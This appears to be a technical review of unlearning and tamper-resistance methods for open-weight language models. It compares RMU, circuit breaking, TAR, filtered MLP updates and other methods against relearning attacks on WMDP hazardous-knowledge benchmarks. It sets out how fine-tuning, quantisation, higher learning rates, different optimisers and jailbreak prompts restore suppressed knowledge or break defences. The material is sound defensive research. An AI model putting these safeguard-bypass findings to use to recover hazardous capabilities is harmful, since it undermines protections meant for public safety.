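Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a simple example. A model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $abX$, where the input $X$ is either 1 or −1. The unwanted knowledge is that the right answer equals $X$, so a model with $ab = 1$ has it. To unlearn it, the developer minimises the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(abX)^2$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab)^2$ because $X^2$ is always 1. This loss is zero at both $(a,b) = (0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Both models output 0 for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

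An attacker who wants the knowledge back trains the model on the right answers. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

At $(0,1)$ the gradients are −1 and 0, so one step of size 1 takes the model to $(1,1)$, where it outputs $X$ and has fully recovered. At $(0,0)$ both gradients are 0, so gradient descent never moves the model.

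The unlearning loss is the same at both settings, so where the model ends up depends on where it started. If the steps are very small, $b^2 - a^2$ stays constant during unlearning. A model that starts at $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 2)$, where it has the knowledge, ends near $(0, 1.94)$ and relearns almost at once. One that starts at $(1,1)$ approaches $(0,0)$ more and more slowly and never reaches it. Unlearning for a hundred times longer makes the remaining weights only about ten times smaller, and they grow back exponentially during relearning. Training longer on the same loss is therefore a poor substitute for using a better loss.

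The objective in Fan and colleagues' formula would separate the two settings. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the worst change raises the unlearning loss to about 0.005 around $(0,1)$ but only to about 0.00001 around $(0,0)$. But their algorithm estimates the worst change from the gradient of the forget penalty, which in this example is zero at both settings. An objective that favors the right solution on paper can stop favoring it when it is approximated to make training practical.

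The example is an imperfect model of removal. An attacker who adds a little noise to both weights will usually escape from $(0,0)$. The model at $(0,0)$ has also lost some of its ability to learn, along with the knowledge. An oracle that started from random weights and never saw the task would almost certainly have a non-zero $b$, so it would learn the task faster.

The same example can also support Lee's view. Suppose that $b$ also feeds a second output, $cbZ$, where $Z$ is another input and $c$ another weight, and that the developer wants to keep this output. Then $b$ can't be zero, so the only way to remove the first output is to set $a$ to zero, which leaves $b$ available for relearning. If knowledge is shared in this way, as the sharing premise holds, better objectives can help only if some solution that preserves the retained abilities also makes the removed knowledge slow to relearn.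 Sondej and Yang are betting that sharing is only partial, so that each fact has a part of its own that can be removed.

### Slow recovery and broken models

The easiest way to make a model relearn slowly is to damage its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through unlearning on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some of the versions that recovered little had already lost their general abilities, so their apparent resistance doesn't show that unlearning worked. An objective that rewards slow recovery therefore needs a strict check that the model keeps its other abilities.

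An unlearned model does not always relearn faster than an oracle. *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image generators on 20 examples of what they had unlearned. Every unlearned model recovered less than the oracle on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and more than the oracle on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. These were single runs of 50 steps on small generators.

### Predictions

The table below compares what the two views imply for five changes a researcher could make. The entries are inferences from the arguments, and proponents have made few of these predictions themselves.

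| Change | If pretraining spreads knowledge too widely for cheap removal | If better objectives can remove it | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger objective, small compute budget | Relearning slows somewhat or other abilities suffer, and a gap to the oracle remains | The gap to the oracle closes with little damage | No |
| Longer and harsher relearning tests | The resistance of every cheap method fades | The resistance of output-based methods fades, but a model trained on a good objective keeps to the oracle's pace | Only about output-based methods |
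| Larger weight changes | Relearning slows, but repairing the damage takes a lot of compute | Relearning slows if the right weights change, and repair can be cheap | Yes, that relearning can slow |
| Larger models | The gap remains, and closing it takes more compute as the shared structure grows | The gap depends mainly on the objective | No |
| Same objective applied during pretraining | It works much better than it would afterwards, because the shared structure is still forming | It works, with a smaller advantage over using it afterwards | Yes, that it works |

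Success with very large weight changes would not settle the dispute. If a developer keeps mixing random values into the weights, repairing the model amounts to retraining it, which Lee accepts as removal. The compute spent on repair distinguishes the two views. Success during pretraining wouldn't settle the dispute either, unless someone ran the same objective on a finished model and compared the results.

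The predictions about larger models are the least certain. It is unclear whether Lee's exception for sparse, interpretable models applies to them, and the case for better objectives includes no claim about whether a larger network's abilities would overlap more or be more separate.

The first two rows are the most useful test, but only when taken together, because a stronger objective can look good under a short attack. After relearning on 20 examples, Fan and colleagues' method kept accuracy on WMDP's biology questions 13 percentage points lower than the ordinary version of the same loss did. After 60 examples the gap was 8 points, with the improved version at 55% and the ordinary one almost back to its original accuracy. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of forget or related examples fully restored the lost knowledge in models unlearned by redirecting their activations,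 so acting inside the network is not enough by itself. Neither result rules out a better objective. It would count against the view if each new objective kept its lead under short attacks and lost it under long ones, while an oracle given the same training stayed well below the unlearned models in accuracy.

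## Objectives that act on internal representations

Two models that make the same predictions can still have different hidden activations, so a loss computed from activations can sometimes distinguish them when an output-based loss can't. Sondej and Yang saw a sign of this in Llama 3.1 8B. Training the model to give the right next token a low score stopped it from producing hazardous answers, but it could still recognise them in a multiple-choice list. Training with losses on internal activations removed both abilities.

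The same objection applies to activations, though. The layers up to the chosen one form a smaller network whose output is the activation $h_\theta$. The forget loss $F(h_\theta)$ is therefore the same for any two settings of those layers that produce the same activations, and it doesn't depend on the later layers.

An internal loss can do worse than an output loss if it leaves the later weights able to use the old activation. In the model with two weights that outputs $abX$, the activation between the weights is $aX$. Pushing this activation to zero by minimising the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(aX)^2$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, gives a gradient only to $a$. A model that starts at $(1,1)$ therefore moves to $(0,1)$, where one relearning step restores everything. The output loss would have moved the same model towards $(0,0)$, where recovery is much slower.

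### What RMU changes and what its retain term protects

RMU's forget term pushes the activation of every forget token towards the same point, $c\,u$. If training reached that point exactly, every token in a hazardous text would have the same activation at the chosen layer, and later layers would receive no information about the content. But RMU changes only three layers. The earlier layers still compute the original features, and the later ones can still use them. Relearning only has to undo a shift that is much the same for every hazardous fact, so training on some of the facts should bring back the others.

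*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, by a group that did not design RMU, evaluates RMU on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and relearning raised it to 54.6%.

The retain term keeps activations close to their original values at one layer, and only on the retain text, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that this text doesn't exercise. In the same tests, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 52.8% after cyber unlearning and to 45.5% after biology unlearning, although the group had chosen retain text from matching subjects. Li and colleagues had measured a loss of only one percentage point on Zephyr-7B, so the damage from RMU depends heavily on the model, the data and the tuning.

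One thing that needs tuning is $\alpha$, the weight on the retain term. Atil and colleagues found that its best value varied so much between models and datasets that they had a reinforcement-learning rule adjust it during training, which is all that "meta-learned" means in their description of the method. The final values they report run from 0.41 for Olmo 3 7B to 78 for Mistral 7B. They also replaced RMU's squared distances with angles:

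$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[1 - \cos(h_\theta(t), u)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[1 - \cos(h_\theta(t), h_{\text{ref}}(t))\big]$$

The scaling factor $c$ drops out because cosine similarity ignores length. The rationale is that an activation's direction carries the important information, so the loss should not penalize harmless changes in length.

The new loss's designers score models by multiplying forgetting by retained ability, after correcting both for guessing. On Mistral 7B, the new loss scored 0.43, compared with 0.40 for RMU and 0.28 for the untouched model. The gains on Qwen 2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B were also small. The score on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.00, almost certainly because the model's general ability collapsed. The forgetting score could be zero only if the model answered nearly every hazardous question correctly, so its MMLU accuracy must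 have fallen to about the level of guessing. The designers ran these tests themselves and did not test relearning.

### Circuit breaking and representation noising

Circuit breaking, a method from 2024, has no random target. It trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, until activations on harmful text are orthogonal to the original ones, meaning at right angles to them. Its forget loss is

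$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \max\big(0, \cos(h_\theta(t), h_{\text{ref}}(t))\big)$$

A retain term penalises any change from the original activations on harmless text. Because of the maximum, the loss reaches its lowest value once an activation is at a right angle to the original, so turning it further does not reduce the loss.

An activation can be orthogonal to the original without losing any information. Suppose it consists of two numbers, $(x, y)$, and the adapters rotate it to $(-y, x)$. The new activation is always at right angles to the old one, so the loss is zero, and nothing in the loss favours destroying the information over rotating it. Later layers would process the new activation incorrectly and the model might write nonsense, but the reverse rotation recovers $(x, y)$ exactly. An attacker who learned that rotation from a few facts could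 apply it to all the others.

Sondej and Yang compared circuit breaking with their own method, again on Llama 3.1 8B. When they allowed loss on Wikipedia text to rise by at most 0.1%, neither circuit breaking nor gradient difference lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by more than one percentage point. When they raised the limit to 3%, circuit breaking worked for a while on the cyber questions, until the retain training abruptly reversed the effect. In a separate search over layers, with a 0.5% limit and no retain training, accuracy on cyber questions after relearning was between 55% and 57% wherever they applied circuit breaking.

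Representation noising, also from 2024, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise at every layer. A network that contains no randomness can't produce true noise. It can only turn text into activations with the same statistics as noise, and a complicated enough scramble of the text would have those statistics too. The content would be beyond the reach of any rotation if the activations were unrelated to the text, but matching the statistics of noise doesn't guarantee that. Sondej and Yang point out that representation noising, like circuit breaking, relies on retain training to repair the damage it does. They found such repair very slow and resource-intensive, but they did not test representation noising.

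### Collapse of irrelevant representations

Sondej and Yang's method, collapse of irrelevant representations, changes how a loss turns into a weight update. It works on the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process one token at a time and where, on the evidence they cite, a model keeps most of its factual knowledge. For a single token, the update to an MLP's weight matrix is

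$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the module, $g$ is the gradient at its output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a sentence about Paris, both vectors mostly reflect things it shares with many other sentences, which is why unlearning it also weakened the fact about Madrid.

To filter out the shared part, they first run the forget text through the model and record $a$ and $g$ at each MLP. They then compute the mean of each kind of vector and its principal components, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. Next they subtract the part of each vector that lies along the mean and the top components:

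$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

Here $\hat m$ is the direction of the mean and $v_i$ is the $i$-th component. They treat the gradients the same way, build the update from what remains, and recompute the components after each pass through the data. They removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well.

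The method assumes that a direction shared by many forget sentences is irrelevant to any one fact. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this assumption suits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the representations behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text.

They pair the filter with a loss they call MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP's output $m_\theta$ towards a right angle with the original output $m_{\text{ref}}$. The loss minimises $\max(0, m_\theta \cdot m_{\text{ref}})$, scaled by the typical size of the original. They prefer this dot product to circuit breaking's cosine because adding a large random vector to an activation lowers the cosine without removing any of the original activation. In their tests, cosine losses tended to enlarge activations and did more damage for the same amount of unlearning. This is evidence against the view that changes in size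 are harmless. It may also explain why Llama 3.1 8B collapsed under the cosine version of RMU, but nobody has tested this.

The choice of layers also mattered. When the filter and MLP breaking were combined, cyber accuracy after relearning was 37% if they targeted layers 6 to 12 of the model's 32, and 41% to 48% if they targeted other ranges.

In their main test, they unlearned 112 biology and 165 cyber questions, using three short sentences per question as the forget set. They stopped once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then fine-tuned on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and recorded peak accuracy on the rest. They report that their method reduced accuracy after relearning by 80 times as much as the best rival did on biology, and by 30 times as much on cyber. The ratios are large mainly because the rivals barely reduced accuracy. They also claim 30 times less disruption, but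 this largely reflects the stopping rules, which allowed the rivals a 3% rise in loss.

The group that retested RMU also retested this method, which makes a better comparison. Their accuracies on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, were:

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | MMLU after cyber unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
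| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| RMU with the filter | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| MLP breaking with the filter | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking with the filter and minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7 |

Moving the loss from RMU's layer to the MLP outputs did not by itself slow relearning. The filter almost eliminated the loss of general ability, and combined with MLP breaking it greatly reduced recovery. So the gain comes more from choosing which part of the update to keep than from acting inside the network.

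Relearning still brought back 17 percentage points on the cyber questions, but some of this may not be recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang noticed that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cyber questions where relearning helped, compared with 14% of the others. Fine-tuning could have taught the model to favour detailed answers, which would raise an oracle's score too. Neither group had an oracle, so it is unknown how much of the 37.2% to discount.

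The last row of the table adds the group's own technique, minor component unlearning. It removes the largest principal components from the activations before calculating the loss, which steers the changes into directions where activations vary little. The reason comes from a simplified analysis that treats the model as linear near its starting weights. In that analysis, the share of a change that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is roughly

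$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma^2 T)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of activations in that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover equally. Earlier methods mostly change the high-variance directions, and in Llama 3.1 8B relearning often reversed over 90% of those changes. When the group removed 32 random directions instead of the largest ones, cyber accuracy after relearning was 37.6% instead of 31.6%, which supports their explanation.

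If the formula holds, a developer could use far less compute than pretraining to make changes that relearning reverses slowly, which Lee doubts is possible. But the formula also predicts full recovery eventually. The group argues that some changes would resist even a long attack, because gradients in low-variance directions differ from example to example and average out. That argument is less rigorous, and the only results for this technique come from its designers.

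### Unlearning one block at a time

Guo and colleagues aim at the same problem, updates that leave most of the network alone, but their loss is ordinary gradient difference on the model's outputs. What they control is which layers have to change. Their method, KUnBR, begins with a warm-up in which gradient difference adjusts the whole model. Then they score each layer $\ell$ by the average size of its gradient on the forget set,

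$$K_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L \rVert_1$$

and call the result its knowledge density. They divide the layers into eight blocks and pick the six with the highest totals, excluding any block that contains the last two layers.

The method inserts each chosen block from the warmed-up model into the original model, freezes every other layer, and runs gradient difference again. The surrounding layers can't change to mask the knowledge, so the loss can improve only through changes to the inserted block. The block then goes back into the unlearned model.

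The name "knowledge density" is debatable because a layer can have a large gradient without storing the fact. The gradient shows only that small changes to the layer would affect the answer. Guo and colleagues exclude the last two layers because they suspect that the high scores there come from the layers' role in producing output rather than from stored knowledge.

Reinsertion made KUnBR much more resistant to relearning on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Unlearning lowered accuracy on WMDP from 65.6% to 29.2%, and relearning raised it to 38.8%, compared with 62.4% after relearning without reinsertion. The method was less resistant on Zephyr-7B, where relearning raised accuracy from 23.6% to 42.7%, recovering more than half of what unlearning had removed.

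Guo and colleagues ran all the tests described here, and their results suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings, although they describe it as robust. On questions about the years of historical events, accuracy after relearning ranged from 15% to 50% as the number and size of the blocks changed, with no clear pattern. In one configuration, relearning lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 29.1%, which suggests that the fine-tuning run damaged the model, but they do not give the length of that run. They compare general ability across six unlearned models but give no scores for the untouched Llama, so the loss from unlearning is unknown.

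### Related and unrelated fine-tuning

Such differences in data and relearning runs make it hard to rank methods across studies. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 12 methods, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and WMDP's biology questions, and sorted the methods into three families. Output-based methods, including gradient difference and negative preference optimisation, drive predictions away from those of the reference model. Representation methods, including RMU and circuit breaking, disrupt activations. Refusal-based methods train the model to decline, for example by answering "I don't know". Members of the team had developed three of the output-based methods, and the comparison did not include representation noising.

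Each unlearned model was fine-tuned in two ways. The related run used 100 steps of four examples each from the forget set. The unrelated run used 250 steps of 32 examples each from school mathematics, sentiment classification or a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Related fine-tuning brought back more of the unlearned knowledge. Among methods without special defences against relearning, the output-based ones generally resisted related fine-tuning better than the other two families. Under unrelated fine-tuning the order could reverse, and RMU held up better than negative preference optimisation on the multiple-choice questions.

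One plausible reason is that RMU's changes mainly affect the processing of hazardous text. If Chen and colleagues are right about which weights fine-tuning can move, fine-tuning on mathematics problems would mostly leave those changes intact. Negative preference optimisation does broader damage, which fine-tuning on almost any sensible text might help to repair. In one comparison, both methods brought accuracy on the hazardous questions to 27% or 28%, but accuracy on MMLU was 60% after RMU and 46% after negative preference optimisation. When asked for a free-form answer to a hazardous question, the RMU model wrote a grammatical but irrelevant sentence, while the other model repeated one meaningless string.

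Some of the apparent resistance of output-based methods may therefore come from broken models. Fan and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for why jailbreaks often fail against them. The related run also trains on the forget set with no oracle for comparison, so it may have taught the models some of what they seemed to recover.

### Erased, or only scrambled

For RMU and circuit breaking, the relearning results point to scrambling. Fan and colleagues also looked at the scores the models gave the four answer letters. RMU left these at about their original size but changed their order, which they describe as "reordering rather than erasing signals". Negative preference optimisation can hide knowledge too, even though it pushed all four scores close to zero. In another test, they used it to unlearn material from the Harry Potter books and then quantised the model, storing each weight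 with fewer bits. At four bits, the model's score on questions about the books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Rounding the weights can't add knowledge, so the knowledge must still have been in them.

A researcher could test for the kind of scrambling in the rotation example by training a linear map on some hazardous facts to turn the altered activations back into the originals. They would then insert the map into the unlearned model and ask about other hazardous facts. If the model answered correctly, the information was still in the altered activations. A failure would be less conclusive, because RMU could remove the information from one layer's activations while the weights in other layers still held it.

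Relearning some facts and testing on others is harder to pass because relearning can change all the weights. A method that scrambles every fact in the same way fails this test. The filtered updates come closest to passing, with 29.7% biology accuracy after relearning, compared with 25% for guessing. They may have removed the facts, or they may have scrambled each one differently. If they scrambled each one differently, the weights would still contain the answers and the method would fail Deeb and Roger's strict definition, but relearning some facts would not help an attacker recover the others.

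An oracle, meaning a model pretrained without the facts, would settle how to interpret the remaining few points, and training one at small scale would take little compute. A team could pretrain two models on the same corpus, one with a set of facts and one without, apply the filtered updates to the first, and then fine-tune both on half of the facts. If the two models' accuracy on the other half stayed equal throughout a long run, that would mean the updates had removed the facts at that scale.

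## Objectives trained to withstand relearning

The filtered updates that Sondej and Yang use resist relearning because of where they fall in the weights. Their loss makes no reference to anyone who might train the model later. Another family of methods brings that later learner into the training. The developer simulates a fine-tuning run, measures how much unwanted knowledge has come back by the end, and adjusts the weights the run started from so that less comes back next time. In general form, the developer solves

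$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} F\big(A(\theta)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \Big]$$

Here $A$ is a learner, a procedure that turns the released weights $\theta$ into fine-tuned weights $A(\theta)$. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of learners the developer worries about, and $F$ is a penalty that is high when a model shows the knowledge. Fan and colleagues' formula is the special case where the learner only adds a small shift to the weights, $A(\theta) = \theta + \delta$.

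Nobody can solve this as written. The set of possible learners covers every choice of data, optimiser, learning rate and length of run, so developers pick a few. Finding the worst of them would take a search at every step, so they often average instead. They also simplify the derivative. For a learner that takes one step of size $\eta$ on its own loss $\ell$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F\big(A(\theta)\big) = \big(I - \eta H_\ell(\theta)\big)\, \nabla F\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

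where $H_\ell$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$. A run of 64 steps multiplies 64 such matrices together. The usual shortcut drops them all. It takes the gradient of the penalty at the fine-tuned weights and applies it directly to the starting weights, as if the learner would always move by the same amount.

### What the simulation adds

The model with two weights, which outputs $abX$ and has the forget penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab)^2$, shows why simulating relearning can help. Ordinary unlearning can stop at $(0,1)$, one relearning step away from full recovery. If the developer simulates that step, the simulated weights move to $(1,1)$, where the gradient of the penalty is $(1,1)$. Subtracting a tenth of this gradient from the starting weights gives $(-0.1, 0.9)$. The same relearning step then produces $ab = 0.70$ instead of 1, and further updates lower this value again. At $(0,0)$,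 the simulated step leaves the weights unchanged and the penalty's gradient is zero, so the developer does not update them. Even with the shortcut, the objective distinguishes $(0,1)$ from $(0,0)$.

However, the result depends on which learner is simulated. The weights $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ get a perfect score against a learner that takes a single step of size 1, because that step moves them to $(\tfrac{7}{18}, 0)$, where $ab = 0$. A learner that takes three steps reaches $ab = 0.52$, and one that takes four reaches 1.14, slightly beyond the full value of 1. Even before fine-tuning, this model outputs $-X/3$, so anyone who flipped the sign of its answers would already have the knowledge. Simulating longer runs rules out this solution, but any finite set of simulated learners leaves room for solutions that work only against that set.

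### TAR

Training a model to anticipate the effects of further training is a form of meta-learning. Henderson and colleagues had used it on small BERT-style models before *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The paper's method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses the knowledge, then makes 750 further updates, each against simulated fine-tuning runs of 64 steps on varying data. The penalty is averaged over the sampled runs, and the gradient uses a first-order approximation. Even with one simulated run per update, carrying out every run in full would take 48,000 fine-tuning steps, far more computation than RMU but very little compared with pretraining.

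The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had trained the model to make the learner's loss as high as possible after the run. Tamirisa and colleagues found that, with this penalty, the learner's loss rose sharply for a few steps and then fell, so the learner recovered quickly. When they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning predictions spread over many tokens, the simulated learner made less headway as training went on, until it made little progress at any point in its run.

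They tested the result against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the share of weights trained. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and the average across attacks afterwards.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
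| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

On these averages, most of TAR's suppression survived relearning, while the RMU model returned almost to its level before unlearning. But TAR also lowered accuracy on the unrelated subjects of MMLU by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by 12.6 points for the biology version, while RMU lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Some of TAR's advantage may come from this damage, since a damaged model relearns slowly whatever objective it was trained on.

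An average over attacks also gives little information about the strongest one, and an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR held up less well against fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates it had not simulated. They had added some of the attacks during development, after finding that those attacks broke earlier versions. They expected that developers could patch such gaps one at a time.

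TAR was less effective at preserving refusals, which are a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3. MUDMAN, a 2025 method by Sondej and co-authors, keeps the simulated fine-tuning but masks updates that would also harm retained knowledge. This addresses TAR's side effects more than the question of which kinds of fine-tuning to simulate.

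### Flat losses, small gradients and shifted activations

A small shift in the weights costs much less to simulate than a training run. For a shift $\delta$, the forget penalty becomes approximately

$$F(\theta + \delta) \approx F(\theta) + \nabla F(\theta) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ now holds the second derivatives of $F$. In a model that has just finished unlearning, the first two terms are close to zero. The curvature, $H$, then decides how much knowledge a given shift brings back.

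For a single weight, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2} h d^2$, where $d$ is how far the weight has moved since unlearning and $h$ is the curvature. The penalty is zero before the weight moves, whatever the curvature. If $d$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 with a curvature of 100 and 0.005 with a curvature of 1. Fan and colleagues built sharpness-aware unlearning on this idea, training the model towards flatter, lower-curvature solutions.

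The same formula also shows how little flatness guarantees. With a curvature of 1, the penalty reaches 0.5 once the weight has moved by 1 instead of 0.1. Cutting the curvature a hundredfold therefore makes the learner travel ten times as far, and nothing in the objective limits how far it travels. This may be why the method's lead over the ordinary version of the same loss shrank when Fan and colleagues relearned on more examples. (Lee and colleagues also used the method as a rival to their own approach, which relies on distillation. Curvature depends, too, on how one chooses to write the weights.)

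Invariance-based unlearning, another proposal from 2025, tries to reduce how much later fine-tuning changes the weights. A single fine-tuning step moves them by $\delta = -\eta \nabla \ell(\theta)$, so the method penalises the gradient that some ordinary fine-tuning task would produce. If that gradient is near zero, fine-tuning on the task should barely change the unlearned weights. This should help most when customers fine-tune for unrelated purposes. It may help less against someone who trains on the forbidden subject, because a small gradient on mathematics problems, for example, need not imply a small gradient on that subject.

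Latent adversarial training shifts hidden activations instead of weights. During training, an inner search looks for the small change to the activations that does most to bring back the unwanted behaviour, and the outer step trains the model to behave well despite it. The connection with relearning is that a change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix changes its output, for an input activation $a$, by $\Delta W a$, and

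$$\lVert \Delta W a \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert\, \lVert a \rVert$$

So a model that withstands every activation shift of size $\varepsilon$ at that point also withstands any change to that one matrix of size up to $\varepsilon / \lVert a \rVert$. But real fine-tuning changes every layer at once, and the shifts accumulate from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues proposed a related method, which trains a model to keep its internal representations steady under perturbation. Tamirisa and colleagues criticised this method and two other defences of refusals, as a group, for having faced only small sets of fine-tuning attacks or having shown limited robustness.

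### A two-level method without a learner

These methods are often called bilevel because they nest one optimisation problem inside another, but a bilevel method need not simulate a later learner. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes one whose inner loop takes a few training steps on the retain set before each forgetting step, to repair damage from the previous forgetting step.

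The outer loop then raises the model's uncertainty on forget text up to a limit. If $p_t$ is the model's prediction for token $t$, $H(p_t)$ its entropy and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.7. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss on a token falls to exactly zero once the model is as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among about 3,800 options. The method leaves that token alone from then on, which protects the rest of the model. A separate multiplier increases the weight on retained knowledge whenever the loss on it exceeds a budget, and lowers it again only slowly.

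This method resisted jailbreak prompts better than relearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used it to unlearn facts about invented authors from a Llama model with one billion weights, and two jailbreak prompts then succeeded on fewer than 3% of the questions. When they fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass through the forget set, a composite score for forgetting and retained ability fell by 69% on average. The score fell by 61% for PDU, a competing method that uses neither the repair loop nor the limit on uncertainty.

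These figures come from a single random seed, and an oracle trained on the answers would also have learned them, so the figures are better evidence about the comparison than about how much knowledge was left in the weights. Still, the method's design gives a plausible reason for the failure. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that the method stops when it has done just enough to hide the facts, with no margin against an adversary, and they propose adding an adversarial objective to the outer loop. The method also freezes the original weights and trains only adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model. Switching the adapters off restores the reference model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as a convenience because it lets a developer undo a mistake, but it also means that the original knowledge remains complete in the frozen weights.

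### Tests by other groups

Developers of a defence choose which attacks to report, so tests by others are stronger evidence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ran the same relearning test on ten earlier methods. (This is not the paper with the two-weight example.) They fine-tuned versions of Llama with eight billion weights on WMDP's biology material for up to about 500 steps, at five learning rates with three seeds each, and recorded how many steps each model took to pass 60% accuracy. The table shows some of the results, with learning rates as multiples of the lowest.

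| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% at the end | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 28.2% | 50.6% at the end | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| The same, sharpness-aware | 27.5% | 45.6% at the end | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% at the end | 223 | 70 | 50 |
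| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% at the end | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR resisted relearning as its designers reported. After about 500 steps the model's accuracy was barely above where it started, and no other method in the table came close. But accuracy passed 60% in 126 steps at five times that rate, and in fewer than 80 steps at higher rates, so testing only the lowest rate would have made the defence look successful.

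The two rows for negative preference optimisation show that sharpness-aware training added little. The sharpness-aware model ended 5 points lower at the lowest rate, needed a few more steps at the middle rates, and needed 17 more at the highest, where results varied widely between runs. Gradient difference, which doesn't simulate relearning during training, was about as slow to recover as TAR at most rates. Its average of 223 steps has a spread of 248, so at least one run probably never reached 60%. The results don't include how much general ability each model had lost before relearning, so some of these delays could be due to that loss.

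Rosati and colleagues include their own defence in the same comparison, so they have an interest in the others failing. But their figures for the older methods fit what the designers of those methods had already conceded, and they cite an earlier evaluation of the durability of safeguards by Qi and colleagues as having similar findings. Che and colleagues (2025) argued more generally that tampering with a model's weights tests its capabilities more rigorously than prompting does.

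TAR had some effect. At the four higher learning rates, its model took three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model to reach the same accuracy. The results do not show how much of the knowledge remained, because there was no oracle version of the same Llama model for comparison. The undefended model started at only 48.2% and itself needed training to pass 60%, so every row of the results partly reflects learning from the new data.

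### Why a defence fails against a learner it never met

In the small example, a few extra steps defeated a defence trained against a one-step learner. The language-model results suggest that some other differences also matter.

Resistance to relearning depends partly on the optimiser used to relearn. Suppose the learner's loss is steep in one direction, with curvature 10, and recovering the knowledge means moving in another direction where the curvature is only 0.001. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable in the steep direction if its step size exceeds 0.2. At that size, each step closes only $0.2 \times 0.001$, or 0.02%, of the gap in the flat direction, so closing 63% of it takes about 5,000 steps. An optimiser that estimates the curvature and moves further where the loss is flat can close the gap in a few steps. A defence that works by flattening the loss in the direction of recovery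 is therefore effective against plain gradient descent but almost useless against this kind of optimiser.

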